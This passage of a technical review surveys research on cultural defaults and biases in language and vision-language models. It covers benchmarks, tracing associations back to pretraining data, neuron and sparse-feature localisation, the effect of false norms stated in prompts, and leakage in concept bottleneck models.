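A model may give a different answer in Indonesian because the language brings out Indonesian customs or because the model is worse at Indonesian. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, try to separate these effects with text questions in about 80 models and 13 languages. They ask two sets of multiple-choice questions in English and in the local language. One set requires local cultural knowledge and the other doesn't. For each model, set and language they estimate an ability θ from

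P(correct) = σ(θ − b),

where b is the difficulty of the question and σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then calculate

knowledge gap = (θ_local − θ_English on cultural questions) − (θ_local − θ_English on other questions).

The subtraction is meant to cancel general skill in the language. For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest resources, the average difference was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on the others, so the knowledge gap was 0.95. With these differences, a model that would get a question right 50% of the time in English would get it right in the local language 43% of the time if it were a cultural question and 23% of the time if it were not. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

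Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language usually gives better access to local knowledge, even where weaker language skills hide the advantage, but translation could produce some of the same pattern. Their general questions come from Global-MMLU, which was translated from English. Their cultural questions were written in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Each set was therefore first written in the language that the result favours. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, but even a good translation can lose a little of the meaning.

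An auditor can apply the same idea to the party photograph by also asking a question with no cultural content, such as how many candles are on the cake. If the model miscounts them in Indonesian but not in English, a difference between the languages in its claim about the host is weak evidence of a cultural assumption. The log-probabilities of an English sentence and its Indonesian translation aren't directly comparable, because the sentences contain different tokens. It is better to compare the log-probabilities of "The host did not like the gift" and "The host liked the gift" within each language, and then compare the two differences.

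Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, studied the effect of language on image understanding. They define Western bias as

bias = score on Western examples / score on East Asian examples,

so a value of 1 means equal performance. The tasks were to name everyday objects, answer questions about photographs and choose the emotion that a work of art evokes. On each task, more than 90% of the existing models they tested did better on the Western examples. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

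The art task is the closest to the gift example, because viewers from different cultures can interpret the same picture differently. One subset contained works to which most English-speaking annotators assigned a positive emotion and most Chinese-speaking annotators a negative one, or the reverse. Ananthram and colleagues trained their own vision-language models in the same way on top of two language models of equal size. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English text, and Baichuan 2 from a balanced mix of English and Chinese. These were the bias scores on that subset:

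| Language model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

Both the prompt's language and the text used in earlier training seem to affect how a model interprets a picture. The Chinese prompt made more difference when the language model had learned from a lot of Chinese text. However, the two language models come from different developers, so they may differ in more than their mix of languages. All the models are several generations old, and current ones may score quite differently.

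The ratio of the Western score to the East Asian score can fall even when the model gets worse at both. For example, it falls from 1.5 to about 1.17 if the Western score drops from 60% to 42% and the East Asian score from 40% to 36%. A high ratio also isn't always a fault. Adding Chinese captions to the image training of the Baichuan 2 model raised its ratio under English prompts from 2.71 to 5.50. The model may have learned to match each language to the views of its speakers, which some users would want.

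### A wrong norm or an unrecognised object

A model can also make a cultural mistake because it fails to recognise something in the picture. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) built the CulturalBind benchmark to measure this in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. It has 3,216 images of 1,090 cultural concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument often played at weddings. They tested what models knew about each concept when given its name and when given a picture.

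| Model | Describing a concept from its name | Recognising it in an image | Factual questions with the name | Factual questions with an image instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |

GPT-5.2 gave an acceptable description of 90.5% of the concepts. Its recognition score of 44.6 isn't directly comparable, because it is an average of graded marks and because naming an unusual instrument is harder than briefly defining one. The factual questions allow a fairer comparison, since the image version only replaces "the nadaswaram" with "this wind instrument" and adds a picture. GPT-5.2 scored 27.5 points lower on the image version. The gap would probably be smaller if the researchers hadn't removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer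 without the picture.

Nikandrou and colleagues also report that a model's ability to describe a concept only weakly predicted whether it recognised the concept, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.37. The correlation for GPT-5.2 was 0.18, but the model successfully described more than nine in ten concepts, which leaves little variation from which to measure a correlation.

An auditor can find out which kind of mistake a model has made by asking it what the object is and then asking about the custom by name. If the model can't identify the object but describes the custom correctly, it probably made a recognition mistake. If it answers both questions correctly and still makes the wrong claim, it has failed to connect or apply the information in its answers. A batik shirt may be harder to recognise than a wrapped box. A model that identifies it only as a patterned shirt would miss a clue to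 where the party is and keep its default assumption about gifts.

A model taught to recognise an object may still answer factual questions about it incorrectly. Nikandrou and colleagues used several editing methods to correct models that had misidentified a concept. After a single edit, the models named the concept correctly in the edited image 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and method. But their scores on factual questions about the same image stayed between 8% and 28%. This may be because the models identify the concept in layers too late to retrieve the related facts.

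### Changing the form of the question

A judgment may also change because the question is worded differently. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on everyday facts from 16 regions, such as local foods and sports. It asked about each fact in three ways, each with four options.

| What the question gives | What the model chooses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
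| A region, in text | The matching item | 54.0% |
| An item, in text | The matching region | 52.0% |
| A picture of the item | The matching region | 69.8% |

The two text averages are close, but accuracy changed considerably for individual regions. Asking for the region instead of the item raised accuracy for the United States from 64.9% to 77.4% and lowered it for North Korea from 49.5% to 35.5%. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may choose well-represented regions when they are unsure. A model that often guesses "United States" gets more American questions right without knowing more about the country, so part of a high score can come from default guesses.

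On average, the models chose the right region both from the text and from the picture for only 42.2% of the questions. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models integrate the two poorly, but this score can't exceed a model's score on the text alone. GPT-4o was right on both in 60.8% of cases and on the text in 63.4%, so when it answered correctly from the text, it nearly always answered correctly with the picture too. Its inconsistency came mostly from questions it got right only with the picture.

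Pictures helped in BLEnD-Vis but hurt in CulturalBind, probably because the tasks differ. Choosing among four regions is easier than naming an unfamiliar object, and a photograph of a dish may include tableware that reveals the region. An image generator produced the BLEnD-Vis pictures from prompts that named the answer and the region, which could have added such clues. But the artificial images can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy differed by only 1.7% when the researchers used real photographs chosen by people.

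BLEnD-Vis covers visible things, not norms, but its results suggest a control for the party test. The auditor can ask "Did the host like the gift?" and "Was the host disappointed by the gift?" with the same photograph and country. If rewording the question changes the judgment as much as naming Indonesia does, the test hasn't shown an effect of culture.

### Asking for evidence of a norm

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests norms directly, using 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. A model receives a clip, its transcript and a written norm, such as shaking hands during an introduction. It must decide whether a character follows or violates the norm and cite both verbal evidence, such as a quotation, and nonverbal evidence, such as a gesture or a look.

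A large Google model drafted the norms and reference answers, and three annotators from each culture corrected them. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones, so without these corrections, the dataset would have contained many more errors about China. The benchmark keeps 542 cases with high agreement.

Across seven open models, the odds of correctly identifying that a character followed a norm were 57% higher for American clips. The models were also worse at giving nonverbal than verbal evidence. When a model judged correctly, GPT-5 rated the model's evidence against the annotators' on a five-point scale. The researchers then tested one model, InternVL3.5 8B, without parts of the input. Judgments are scored from 0 to 100 by macro F1, which gives equal weight to followed and violated norms.

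| Input | US judgments | US nonverbal evidence | Chinese judgments | Chinese nonverbal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 1.79 | 42.5 | 1.17 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 2.23 | 61.5 | 2.46 |
| Both | 71.5 | 2.20 | 56.4 | 2.61 |

For the American clips, the model did almost as well with the transcript alone as with the transcript and video. A model that cites a handshake may therefore have reached its judgment from the dialogue. Without video, the model still scored 1.79 for nonverbal evidence, compared with 2.20 with video, although it could only have guessed at gestures and looks from what the characters said. So even if the model cites evidence similar to the annotators', that doesn't show that it saw this evidence or used it to reach its judgment.

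The Chinese clips show the opposite pattern, and adding the transcript lowered the judgment score, though not by a statistically significant amount. Varimalla and colleagues suggest that the transcripts may be less accurate or that Chinese communication may rely more on nonverbal cues. Subtitles, which are common on Chinese television, could also contribute by giving the model the dialogue through the video frames.

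The task also tells the model which norm to apply. In the party example, this would be like telling the model "Hosts open gifts after the guests leave" and asking whether the host followed that rule. The answer would show whether the model can apply a stated norm, but not which norm it would have assumed on its own.

### Searching the training data

If a paired test shows that a claim depends on a cultural association, the auditor may want to know where the model learned it. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with OLMo-7B, a text model whose training data are public. The researchers had the model complete sentences like "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then searched the training text for the foods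 and clothes the model had mentioned.

Their method, MEMOED, counts a document as support for a link between a culture and an item if the document mentions both close together and is mostly about that culture. To measure how much it is about the culture, they calculate

signal = log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures).

If the signal is zero or more, the culture and the item must appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model could read at once in training. If the signal is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. For example, a document with six mentions of Japan and three of other countries has a signal of log₂ 2 = 1. A document with three mentions of Japan and four of other countries has a signal of −0.42, so "kimono" would have to appear within two sentences of "Japan".

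For each culture and item they then calculate

contribution score = supporting documents / all documents that mention the item.

They compare this score across all the cultures for which the model mentioned the item, and class the item as memorised for a culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. They use a simpler rule when there are five cultures or fewer. By this test, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items came from memorised associations. The table gives their four categories, with hypothetical gift customs for comparison.

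| Association | Clothing example | A comparable gift custom |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | "Kimono" for Japan | A custom that the training text clearly links to Indonesia |
| Diffuse | "T-shirt" for over half of all cultures | A custom that the model assumes almost everywhere |
| Cross-culture | "Kimono" for Korea | A Japanese custom that the model applies to Indonesia |
| Weak | "Robe" for Japan | A vague idea of politeness derived from a more specific custom |

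Diffuse associations are the type most like a cultural default. Li and colleagues found that the more often an item with this kind of association appeared in the training data, the more cultures the model mentioned it for. A custom that stories describe often could become a default in the same way, even if no one wrote that it applies everywhere.

The threshold of 2.6 would be a problem for shared customs. If k out of n cultures have the same score and the rest score zero, those k cultures are

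√((n − k)/k)

standard deviations above the average. With one culture out of seven, this is √6 ≈ 2.45, so an item that the model mentions for six or seven cultures can never count as memorised, however strong the evidence. Among 110 cultures, an item shared equally by 15 would reach only 2.52. If leaving presents unopened were as widespread as that, the method could not class it as memorised for any of the cultures that do it.

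Norms are also harder to search for than clothes. The word "kimono" is easy to find, but a story can teach a model that hosts open gifts at once even if the story never states that rule. Text-matching tools such as OLMoTrace have the same difficulty because they look for an answer's own wording in the training data. A search for "did not like the gift" could return many stories that have nothing to do with wrapping.

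Suppose a better search found 5,000 stories in which an unopened present is a sign of disappointment. The model could have learned the association from them, but finding them wouldn't show that it used the association for this photograph. It may have made the claim because the host is frowning. The search would find the same stories whichever was the reason, and even if the photograph showed no present.

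Testing the stories' influence would require retraining the model without them and comparing the two models' answers about the photograph. That is expensive for a large model, and the answer might stay the same if the model learned the same association from other stories. The comparison of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 is a much coarser version of this experiment. It suggests that training text affects how models interpret pictures on average, but can't connect one answer to particular documents.

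An auditor can still use the stories to decide what to test next. If most of them describe children's birthday parties, the auditor could replace the children in the photograph with adults, keep the present wrapped, and see whether the claim about the host becomes less likely.

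## Where inside a model do cultural assumptions sit, and can they be isolated?

If a few neurons encoded only the belief that hosts open gifts at once, an auditor could switch them off and see whether the model still made the claim about the host. This would test an assumption that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers have looked for cultural information in neurons, in sparse features and in the routes by which words in the prompt influence the answer. They have been more successful at finding where a model encodes a country than where it encodes a custom.

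### Neurons that fire more for one culture

Before their ablation experiment, Zhao and colleagues had to choose which neurons to switch off. They ran three vision-language models on half of the CVQA questions, using English versions so that skill in other languages would not affect the results, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. A neuron fires at a token if its activation there is above zero. For each neuron and each of 25 cultural groups, they calculated the share of text and image tokens at which the neuron fired. Their score, the Contrastive Activation Margin or ConAct, is

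ConAct = highest firing rate − second-highest firing rate,

and it counts only towards the culture with the highest rate. Here are three neurons with invented firing rates:

| Neuron | Indonesia | Japan | Ireland | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 8% | 20 points, for Indonesia |
| B | 30% | 29% | 2% | 1 point, for Indonesia |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

ConAct would select neuron A and pass over neurons B and C. But neuron B might respond to a custom that Indonesia and Japan share, and neuron C could reflect a cultural default that the model applies everywhere.

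For each culture, the researchers switched off the top 1% of neurons (about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and tested the model on the other half of the questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Matching culture | Other cultures | Random 1% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

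The effect is clearly specific to the matching culture in Qwen and Pangea, but these results are not fully independent because Pangea's language model is a direct predecessor of Qwen's. In LLaVA, the difference is under one point. LLaVA's neurons also vary much less in firing rate between cultures, which left ConAct with few to select. The standard deviation of the firing rate across cultures was larger than the average for only 0.03% of LLaVA's neurons, compared with 12.27% of Qwen's.

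Even in Qwen, the ablation left most of the cultural knowledge intact. Before the ablation, Qwen's accuracy averaged about 57% over the 25 groups. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the 5.52-point loss is about a sixth of the accuracy above guessing.

The results for single cultures are noisy because most groups had only 100 to 200 test questions. When Zhao and colleagues split India into six language groups, switching off the neurons selected for a group changed its accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. Marathi gained the most, with four more of its 101 answers correct. The researchers suggest that some of the selected neurons respond to misleading cues, so switching them off helps, but chance could also produce a difference of four answers.

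A high ConAct score doesn't show what a neuron responds to. Since many CVQA questions are about dishes and landmarks, a neuron selected for Indonesia may respond to Indonesian food but not to Indonesian customs.

### Which layers?

Zhao and colleagues give different locations for these neurons. In their introduction, they report noticeable concentrations in the middle to late layers. In their results for Qwen, which has 28 layers, they describe clusters in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8, with few of these neurons deeper in the network, and in their summary they refer to early to middle layers. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the selection methods pick different neurons. In LLaVA, ConAct selected relatively many neurons from the first seven layers, while a method based on each neuron's difference from its average firing rate selected mainly from layers 15 to 24.

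Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for similar neurons in four language models, using 10 million tokens of text from each of six cultures. The text included proverbs, poems, slang and statements based on surveys of values. For each neuron they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is one culture's share of the neuron's total firing rate and the sum runs over the six cultures. A neuron that fires for only one culture has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally for all six has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

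Culture and language go together in such text, so a neuron that seems to respond to German culture may just respond to the German language. Namazifard and Galke therefore used Wikipedia articles to find the neurons most specific to each language and removed them from the list of culture neurons, which left an average of 56.7%. This doesn't fully separate culture from language. Wikipedia contains little slang and few proverbs, so a neuron that responds to German slang could stay on the list, as could one that narrowly missed the cut-off for language neurons.

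They report that culture neurons are mostly in the upper layers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found clusters in Qwen's early layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by entropy. Switching off the selected neurons in Qwen raised accuracy by 0.56 points on the matching culture and 0.61 points on the others, so the neurons were not specific to a culture when all the questions were in English. Much of what the method finds in multilingual text may be language rather than culture, but the two studies also differ in their data and in the details of the selection.

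### Cultural Embeddings and the Anglophone default

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1. For each statement, they recorded every feature's highest activation at any token. They kept the features that best predicted the country and averaged their activations over each country's statements to get a list of numbers, the country's Cultural Embedding.

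To find out which country a new text resembles most, they choose the country c with the highest value of

cos(a − m, p(c) − m),

where a is the list of the text's feature activations, p(c) is the country's embedding and m is the average embedding of all 22 countries. Subtracting m removes what the countries have in common.

When creative writing prompts named no culture, 33.1% of Gemma-2-9B's responses measured closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom.

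The United States and the United Kingdom together received 60% of the responses, more than the choice of countries would explain. If the responses had been spread evenly over the 22 labels, these two would have received 9%, and all seven Anglophone labels (Australia, Canada, England, Ireland, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the United States) would have received 32%. Separate labels for England and Scotland would, if anything, have taken responses away from the United Kingdom.

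More seriously, the method has to choose a country even for a text without any cultural content. The following example has two features and three countries, whose average embedding is (2.33, 2.33).

| | Activations | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | (1, 1) | (−1.33, −1.33) |
| Country B | (5, 1) | (2.67, −1.33) |
| Country C | (1, 5) | (−1.33, 2.67) |
| Text with neither feature | (0, 0) | (−2.33, −2.33) |

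The empty text has a similarity of 1 with Country A only because Country A has the weakest features. If the United States had a similarly plain embedding, the method would label a bland story American. Testing the method on stories that people had judged culturally neutral would show how often it makes this mistake.

Another result suggests that the measure may favour these two labels. One set of prompts included sentences such as "I am from Thailand" and covered all 22 countries, but 19.8% of the responses were closest to the United States and 15.5% to the United Kingdom. If the model had followed the prompts and the measure had been accurate, each of these shares would have been about 4.5%. Either the model kept writing American and British stories or the measure mislabelled some of the stories for other countries.

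Khanuja and colleagues also steered the model by adding a vector built from a country's embedding to its activations. The labels then became more evenly spread, as expected, because steering pushes the activations towards the same embeddings that the measure uses. Two language models acting as judges provided a more independent comparison. In 48% of cases, they rated the steered stories as more faithful to the culture than stories from prompts that named the country, and in 24% as less faithful. For many countries, then, the model has cultural knowledge that naming the country doesn't fully bring out. Egypt was an exception, where the steered stories won 5 of 25 comparisons and lost 11.

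The features seem to be mostly about topics. One responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries. A feature for when hosts open gifts would be more specific than either.

### The same default in written advice

Arif and colleagues measure the default by comparing a model's advice with documented customs, so they don't have to match each answer to a country. Their benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries. A language model wrote the scenarios from the profiles in the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. They tested three models, using only text.

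The researchers tested each scenario with different additions to the prompt. For the party, the addition named Indonesia, stated the true norm ("Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving") or stated the opposite. Some scenarios also had an addition that stated a value, such as the importance of not offending others. Two language models judged whether each answer matched the documented custom, and each judge agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of freely written answers that matched.

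| Added to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and true norm | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

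The rows with values cover only 3,495 scenarios, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. On those scenarios, naming only the country gave 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4%, about the same overall as stating only the value.

With nothing added to the prompt, the models' answers matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The Anglophone scenarios may be slightly easier, but that can't explain a gap that mostly disappears when the prompt names the country.

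The gap was much smaller when the models chose between two options, at 7.9 points for Llama, −1.4 for Gemma and 11.2 for Qwen. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss a default that strongly affects what a model writes. Arif and colleagues also read 45 answers that conflicted with the customs of other countries. All but one recommended a specific practice, such as using a colleague's first name or treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

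They found a related pattern in the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Let h(country) be these activations when the prompt names the country and h(none) the activations when it doesn't. The relative shift is

|h(country) − h(none)| / |h(none)|.

Naming the United States caused the smallest shift of all 75 countries in each model. Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. This fits the idea that a model treats an unnamed place somewhat like the United States. However, the name of a frequently mentioned country might cause a small shift for other reasons, and the pattern doesn't hold equally for all Anglophone countries. New Zealand's shift was only the 31st smallest in Gemma.

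### A false norm in the prompt

Adding a false norm to a prompt that named the country lowered the share of matching answers by 41 percentage points for Llama, 47 for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. In the two-option test, all three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The scores understate how reasonable some of these answers are. If a user states that hosts open gifts immediately, a model might take this as the rule in one household. In a sample of 15 answers per model that followed a false norm, Qwen attributed the norm to the prompt in 12, whereas Llama presented it as the country's real custom in 12. Those 12 Llama answers would mislead a reader about the country because they don't show that the norm came from the prompt.

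The source of the norm also made a large difference. When the prompt attributed the same false norm to "a guide to local customs", the share of matching answers was between 5.0% and 7.5% in all three models. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", the share rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen.

This affects the party test, because a custom the auditor adds to the prompt may introduce a norm when the model had assumed none. The auditor should therefore compare the effects of two opposite customs. If adding "Hosts here open gifts at once" barely changes the claim but adding "Hosts here open gifts after the guests leave" changes it a lot, it is more plausible that the model had already assumed the first custom.

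### Blocking the norm layer by layer

Arif and colleagues tested where a stated norm takes effect by blocking attention from the answer to the norm's words in chosen layers. The words stayed in the prompt, but the positions after the user's message could no longer receive information from them directly. The test used 400 scenarios with a false norm. Without blocking, 18.0% of Llama's answers and 14.2% of Gemma's matched the true custom. The table shows how many percentage points these rates rose with blocking.

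| Where the norm was blocked | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | +40.0 | +52.2 |
| Middle layers (12–15 of 32 in Llama, 18–23 of 48 in Gemma) | +29.0 | +44.8 |
| An equally wide band of later layers | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Eight selected attention heads in the middle layers | +28.5 | +9.2 |
| Eight random heads in the middle layers | +2.5 | −1.2 |

Blocking the norm in only the middle layers produced most of the effect. In Llama, eight of the 128 heads in those layers accounted for nearly all of it, while in Gemma the effect was spread over more heads. Blocking other text of the same length in every layer didn't produce a similar improvement.

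This kind of blocking doesn't work in most of Qwen's layers, so the researchers replaced the activations at the words stating the norm with an average from the rest of the scenario. Doing this at layer 24 of 64 raised the share of matching answers from 47.0% to 76.5%. Doing it at layer 36 raised the share to only 54.5%, presumably because other positions had already copied the information.

Arif and colleagues also looked separately at the scenarios each model had answered correctly when the prompt named only the country. With a false norm added, Llama still answered 25.5% of these correctly and Gemma 17.6%. Blocking the norm in all layers raised these figures to 88.9% and 85.7%. The researchers conclude that the false norm overrides the models' knowledge of the country without removing it.

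This conclusion is sound but less surprising than it looks. The country's name comes before the norm in these prompts, and information moves only forwards, so the norm can't change what the model computes at the country's name. Blocking the norm therefore leaves something very close to the prompt that the model had already answered correctly.

The experiment also locates something other than a cultural default. The prompt contains no words for the assumption behind the claim about the unopened present, so the experiment has no words to block.

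### Predicting the answer and controlling it

The researchers also tested whether the models encode the conflict between a false norm and the country. They calculated

interaction = h(country and norm) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither),

where each h is the activation vector at the end of a prompt that contains the items in brackets. The interaction is zero if the effects of the country and the norm simply add up. In the early layers, true and false norms produced almost the same interaction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. By the middle layers the similarity had fallen to about 0.7, so the way the model combined the norm with the country had come to depend on whether the two fitted together.

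In Llama and Gemma, this difference hardly predicted whether the model would reject the false norm, with an AUC of 0.575 in both, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen, which rejected false norms most often, the AUC was 0.731.

A probe trained on the full activations did much better, with AUCs of 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. A classifier using only the prompt's words scored between 0.65 and 0.68. The activations before the first word of the answer therefore contain substantial information about what the model will do with the norm.

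In Qwen, a single feature from a sparse autoencoder was nearly as informative, with the best feature reaching an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 on. But when Arif and colleagues switched off a feature that was active when the model rejected the norm, the share of answers rejecting it stayed at 46.2%. Switching the feature on raised the share to 49.5%, and tripling its strength had no further effect. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they reached the output. The feature seems to reflect the decision more than it causes it. An auditor who found a feature that reliably predicted claims about unwanted gifts would need to run the same test before treating it as the source of those claims.

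In Llama and Gemma, no single feature had an AUC above 0.66. This may be partly because the available autoencoders reconstructed these models' activations poorly.

### Training models to resist false norms

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of the models on correct answers to prompts that named only the country. They fine-tuned a second version on those and on prompts with values, true norms and false norms. When a prompt included a false norm, the training answer corrected it first. The table shows the results on scenarios that were not in the training data. In the last two rows, a person in the scenario asks for something that departs from the custom, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on.

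| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true custom despite a false norm, before training | 17.3% | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| After training on countries only | 5.7% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| After training that included corrections | 85.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| Followed a person's genuine request, before training | 74.9% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| After training that included corrections | 25.6% | 36.0% | 21.0% |

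Teaching the models more about countries improved their answers when the prompt contained no norm, but made them even more likely to accept a false one. Training with corrections worked about as well for eight countries left out of the training, including Indonesia, as for those included. The models had therefore learned how to treat stated norms in general, not just facts about particular places. However, this training also lowered scores by 5 to 7 points when the stated norm was true, and reduced compliance with genuine requests by much more. Adding examples of requests to Llama's training raised its compliance with them to 100%, but made it less able to reject false norms when the prompt named no country.

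The training also changed the route found by the blocking experiment. Gemma's middle layers accounted for 49% of the norm's total effect on the model's preference between the two answers before the training, and 3% after it. So a map of where a norm acts in one version of a model may be wrong for the next version.

Such a model would also be harder to test. If adding "Hosts here open gifts after the guests leave" didn't change the model's claim about the host, the model might have relied on the host's expression, or it might have rejected the added sentence.

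### Partly localised or spread out?

Ablation of culture-sensitive neurons supports the view that cultural information is partly localised, at least in Qwen and Pangea. Other results suggest that it is spread across layers. Khanuja and colleagues trained probes to identify the country behind a statement after removing the country's name. The best probe for Gemma-2-9B scored 53.2%, against 4.5% for guessing, and every layer gave more than 30%. In CultureLens, activations were similar for countries whose people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey, at every layer the researchers sampled.

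Neither probing nor ablation gives decisive evidence. A probe may detect information that the model does not use, and if other components compensate for the ablated neurons, localised information will look more spread out than it is.

Zhao and colleagues always switched off 1% of neurons. Varying that share would help show whether cultural information is localised. It would be localised if accuracy on the matching culture fell steeply over the first 1% and then levelled off near chance. If accuracy kept falling slowly as more neurons were removed, with similar losses for other cultures, the information would be spread over neurons that also have other functions.

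Current evidence best fits the view that cultural information is spread widely across a model but depends more on some neurons than on others. The clearest case of localisation is the route from a norm the user states to the answer, which carries the user's words rather than the model's own assumptions.

### What remains untested for images

Only Zhao and colleagues used photographs, and they examined only the feed-forward neurons of the language model. They list the vision encoder, the attention heads and prompts in other languages as open questions. Their test questions were mostly about visible things rather than norms.

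A version of CultureLens with images could close part of this gap. A photograph of guests in batik shirts could replace the sentence "This interaction takes place in Indonesia". Researchers would first have to check that the model recognises batik, since CulturalBind found that models often fail to recognise objects they can describe. They could then state a false norm in the text and see whether it takes effect in the same middle layers.

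Blocking the visual cue would be harder than blocking a sentence, because the tokens for the table or the cake may already contain information about the shirts. Researchers could instead edit the shirts out of the photograph and compare the activations layer by layer to see where the cue to the country takes effect. To find the assumption about gifts, they would also have to repeat the comparison with the present opened.

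## Does requiring a written record of evidence and norms solve the problem?

An auditor of an end-to-end model has to guess which assumption to test, because the model isn't required to write any down. A developer can instead build a system that must produce a readable step before its answer, like the detector's line and the chosen norm in the three-stage version of the gift example. Researchers have tried several such designs, though mostly for classifying pictures or predicting hospital patients' outcomes, not for interpreting customs.

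### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first, g, turns the input x into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "present wrapped". The second, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training usually rewards both correct answers and scores that match concept labels. If f is a weighted sum, an auditor can read its weights and could find a cultural default as a large weight from "present wrapped" to "host did not like the gift", which is more than an end-to-end model offers. That weight would be the same for every party, unless the list also had a concept for the local custom and f could combine the two.

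The scores can carry information that the concept labels don't, which researchers call leakage. For example, f might output "did not like" whenever the score for "present wrapped" is above 0.85.

| Photograph | Score for "present wrapped" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped present, host frowning | 0.9 | Did not like |
| Wrapped present, host smiling | 0.8 | Liked |
| Opened present, host smiling | 0.1 | Liked |

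An auditor would take the first two scores to mean "wrapped" and would not learn that the choice between them depended on the host's face. If the auditor corrected the 0.8 to 1, since the present is plainly wrapped, the answer would change to "did not like".

Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures of leakage. Concepts-task leakage compares what the score ĉ and the true label c reveal about the correct answer y. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it for a single concept as

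CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If every present in a test set is wrapped, and half the hosts frown and disliked their gift, the label reveals nothing about the answer but the scores 0.9 and 0.8 reveal it completely. CTL is then 1. Interconcept leakage makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts.

Low values don't rule out leakage. Both measures can miss information that is present only in a combination of several scores, and they can fail to detect that a model bypasses its concepts entirely. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the standard bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

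Correct concept scores don't rule it out either. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used simple images in which the listed concepts say little about an object's shape. A standard bottleneck got every concept right and still named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. Their explanation is that training rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. They add a penalty of the form

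γ Σ (ĉᵢ − target(cᵢ))²,

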